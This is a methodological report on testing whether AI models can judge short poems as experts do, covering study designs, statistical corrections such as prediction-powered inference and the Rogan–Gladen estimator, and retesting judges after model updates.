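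Results within a single group of 30 or 40 poems are much less precise. The average of the four within-group correlations is more reliable than any one of them, so the plan should use it to decide whether the model can rank poems of similar quality.

### What could the team claim?

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The model matches the experts overall and within the groups | With this prompt, the model judges short English poems about as well as a published poet |
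| It matches them overall but not within the groups | It can separate strong submissions from weak ones, but can't choose between poems of similar quality |
| It matches the lay group but not the experts | It can stand in for lay readers |
| It matches the experts on human poems but overrates AI poems | It judges human poems about as well as a poet, but is unsafe for submissions that may include AI poems |
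| The interval is too wide to tell | None, until the team has more poems or experts |

*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, comes close to the result in the first row. Over 101 tasks, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at an average kappa of 0.60 and 0.61, compared with 0.59 between two experts. But the experts and models checked whether each answer met written criteria, so the result supports only the narrower claim that the models apply those criteria as experts do.

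Claude 3 Opus's correlation of 0.87 on the 90 poems supports at most the second row, because nobody had ranked the poems within each tier. GPT-4's verdicts on dietary and mental health advice are closest to the third row.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the bias in the fourth row when they preferred AI-written sections of papers to the published ones. Li and colleagues point out that training a model to score well with such a judge would produce more of the writing that the judge overrates. At a magazine, the bias could also put AI poems on the shortlist in place of better human ones.

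### A cheaper design in stages

A team with less money can rule out weak models before paying a full panel. In the first stage, which needs no experts, the team drops any model that omits scores, gives nearly every poem the same mark, marks the same poem very differently between runs, or scores scrambled poems above real ones.

Passing these checks proves little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers three times each. One model gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and the other did so for 92%, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the nine raters agreed almost perfectly with one another.

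*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* adds another check, which drops a model if its scores differ too much from those of two leading commercial models. This is riskier, because the model that disagrees may be right. In the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented information in 39 answers where none of the other four judges did. Without experts, the researchers couldn't tell whether these were false alarms or errors the other judges had missed.

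Model judges can also make the same mistakes. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 AI-written poems. Those by the model Gemma averaged 4.56 for relevance to the theme but only 1.72 for following the rules of verse, partly because English words sometimes appeared in the Chinese lines. The model judges had all missed these faults, so comparing their scores with each other would not have revealed the problem.

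The second stage is a small test with experts. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 works for their alternative annotator test. Three poets could rate 50 poems in a combined five hours, for $500 in total. Based on the 2008 figures, a fourth poet's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.44. If a model's correlation were only 0.1, the upper end of its confidence interval would be about 0.37, below the fourth poet's 0.44, and the team could drop the model. A good result would only justify going on to the next stage.

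### Correcting the model's scores

In the third stage, the best model judges the whole collection, experts judge a random sample, and the team uses the sample to correct the model's average. One method is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for model judges:

corrected average = model's average on all the works − model's average error on the expert sample

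Suppose a magazine has 10,000 submissions and wants to know what share its poets would consider publishable. The model accepts 25% of them. In a random sample of 300, the model accepts 78 poems and the poets accept 63, so the model accepts 15 too many, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 25% gives a corrected share of 20%.

If the model and the experts disagree on 21 of the 300 poems, the 95% interval for the corrected share is about ±3 percentage points. With the experts' verdicts alone, the interval would be about ±4.6 points, and narrowing it to ±3 would take about 680 expert verdicts. But if the model and the experts disagreed on 51 poems, the model's verdicts would add almost no precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts how much the model's verdicts count.

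A second method, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, uses the model's error rates. In the sample, the model accepts 60 of the 63 poems that the experts accept (95.2%) and rejects 219 of the 237 that they reject (92.4%). The corrected share is:

(0.25 + 0.924 − 1) / (0.952 + 0.924 − 1) = 0.199

The denominator, 0.876, is known as *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the experts'. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

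This is especially dangerous when researchers estimate a judge's error rates on one kind of work and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which Mistral Large judged two AI systems' answers to biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for one system's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. On the same questions, a correction that assumed equal error rates for both systems could give high confidence that the less accurate system was the more accurate one. A magazine would face the same problem if it corrected the model's verdicts on AI poems using error rates measured on human poems, so the expert sample needs enough poems of each kind.

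The sample also has to be random. If the experts saw only the poems on which several models disagree, the judge's errors on those poems wouldn't represent its errors on the rest. Most of the methods that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking* reviews assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, though some newer ones let researchers choose works as the results come in.

Three experts could judge the 300 poems for this stage in 30 hours, for $3,000. But the correction applies only to averages. The magazine could use it to estimate that about 2,000 of its submissions are publishable, but not to identify which ones. An editor who wants a verdict on each poem still needs a model that has passed the full study.

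### Real decisions and later outcomes

After the panel study, the team could check whether the model also predicts real decisions, such as those of a poetry competition. For a fair test, the model should score every entry before the judging starts, and the team should keep the scores secret until the results are out.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 entries, and 14 of the 20 shortlisted poems are among the model's top 100. A random ranking would put about two there, so the model's ranking clearly reflects something the judges value. But if the judges read only those 100 poems, they would miss 6 of the 20 they shortlisted. With only 20 shortlisted poems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A second jury would help show whether 14 is a good result, because two human juries might not agree on all 20 poems either.

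In medicine, later events can sometimes show whether the experts themselves were right. Senior specialists in Johannesburg who reviewed disputed cases tended to favour the AI diagnosis, but their reviews were still opinions. A biopsy or later scan could settle some of these cases.

Only cases where the model and the doctors disagree can show which is more accurate. If later tests settled 30 such cases and the model was right in 18, chance could easily explain the result. The model would need to be right in at least 21 for reasonably strong evidence that it is more accurate.

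A confirmed diagnosis is also a better check than the patient's recovery. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning may look like a false alarm afterwards. Some patients never return, and those who do may be sicker than the rest, so the cases with known outcomes may not be typical. Poems have no equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis. Whether people still read a poem in 50 years depends partly on fashion and luck, and nobody will be using today's models by then.

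### Retesting after an update

A pass applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of work tested. Sawicki and colleagues gave the 90 poems, one at a time, to three versions of GPT-4 released between November 2023 and May 2024. The correlation with the tiers rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then to 0.62. Changing only the procedure had a similar effect on Claude's results. All these changes improved the results, but an update or a new prompt could also make a judge worse.

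When the judge is updated, the team can run the same 150 poems through the new version for a few dollars and compare its scores with the panel's stored ratings. According to Fiedler, practical guides already recommend testing a new judge on the same human-labelled works as the old one. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.8, a difference of less than about 0.09 between their correlations with the panel could be due to chance.

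Retesting works only while the poems stay out of training data, so the team should publish the ratings but keep the poems private. It could offer to run other researchers' models on them. The poets will eventually want to publish their work, and developers who use results on these poems to choose between model versions will gradually tune their models to the poems. The team therefore has to keep adding new ones. Replacing 30 poems a year would take each expert about an hour and cost $1,200 for the panel.

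Testing a model on a different kind of work requires a new study. The stored ratings can show whether a new model judges short English poems well, but not whether it can judge novels or Persian poems.
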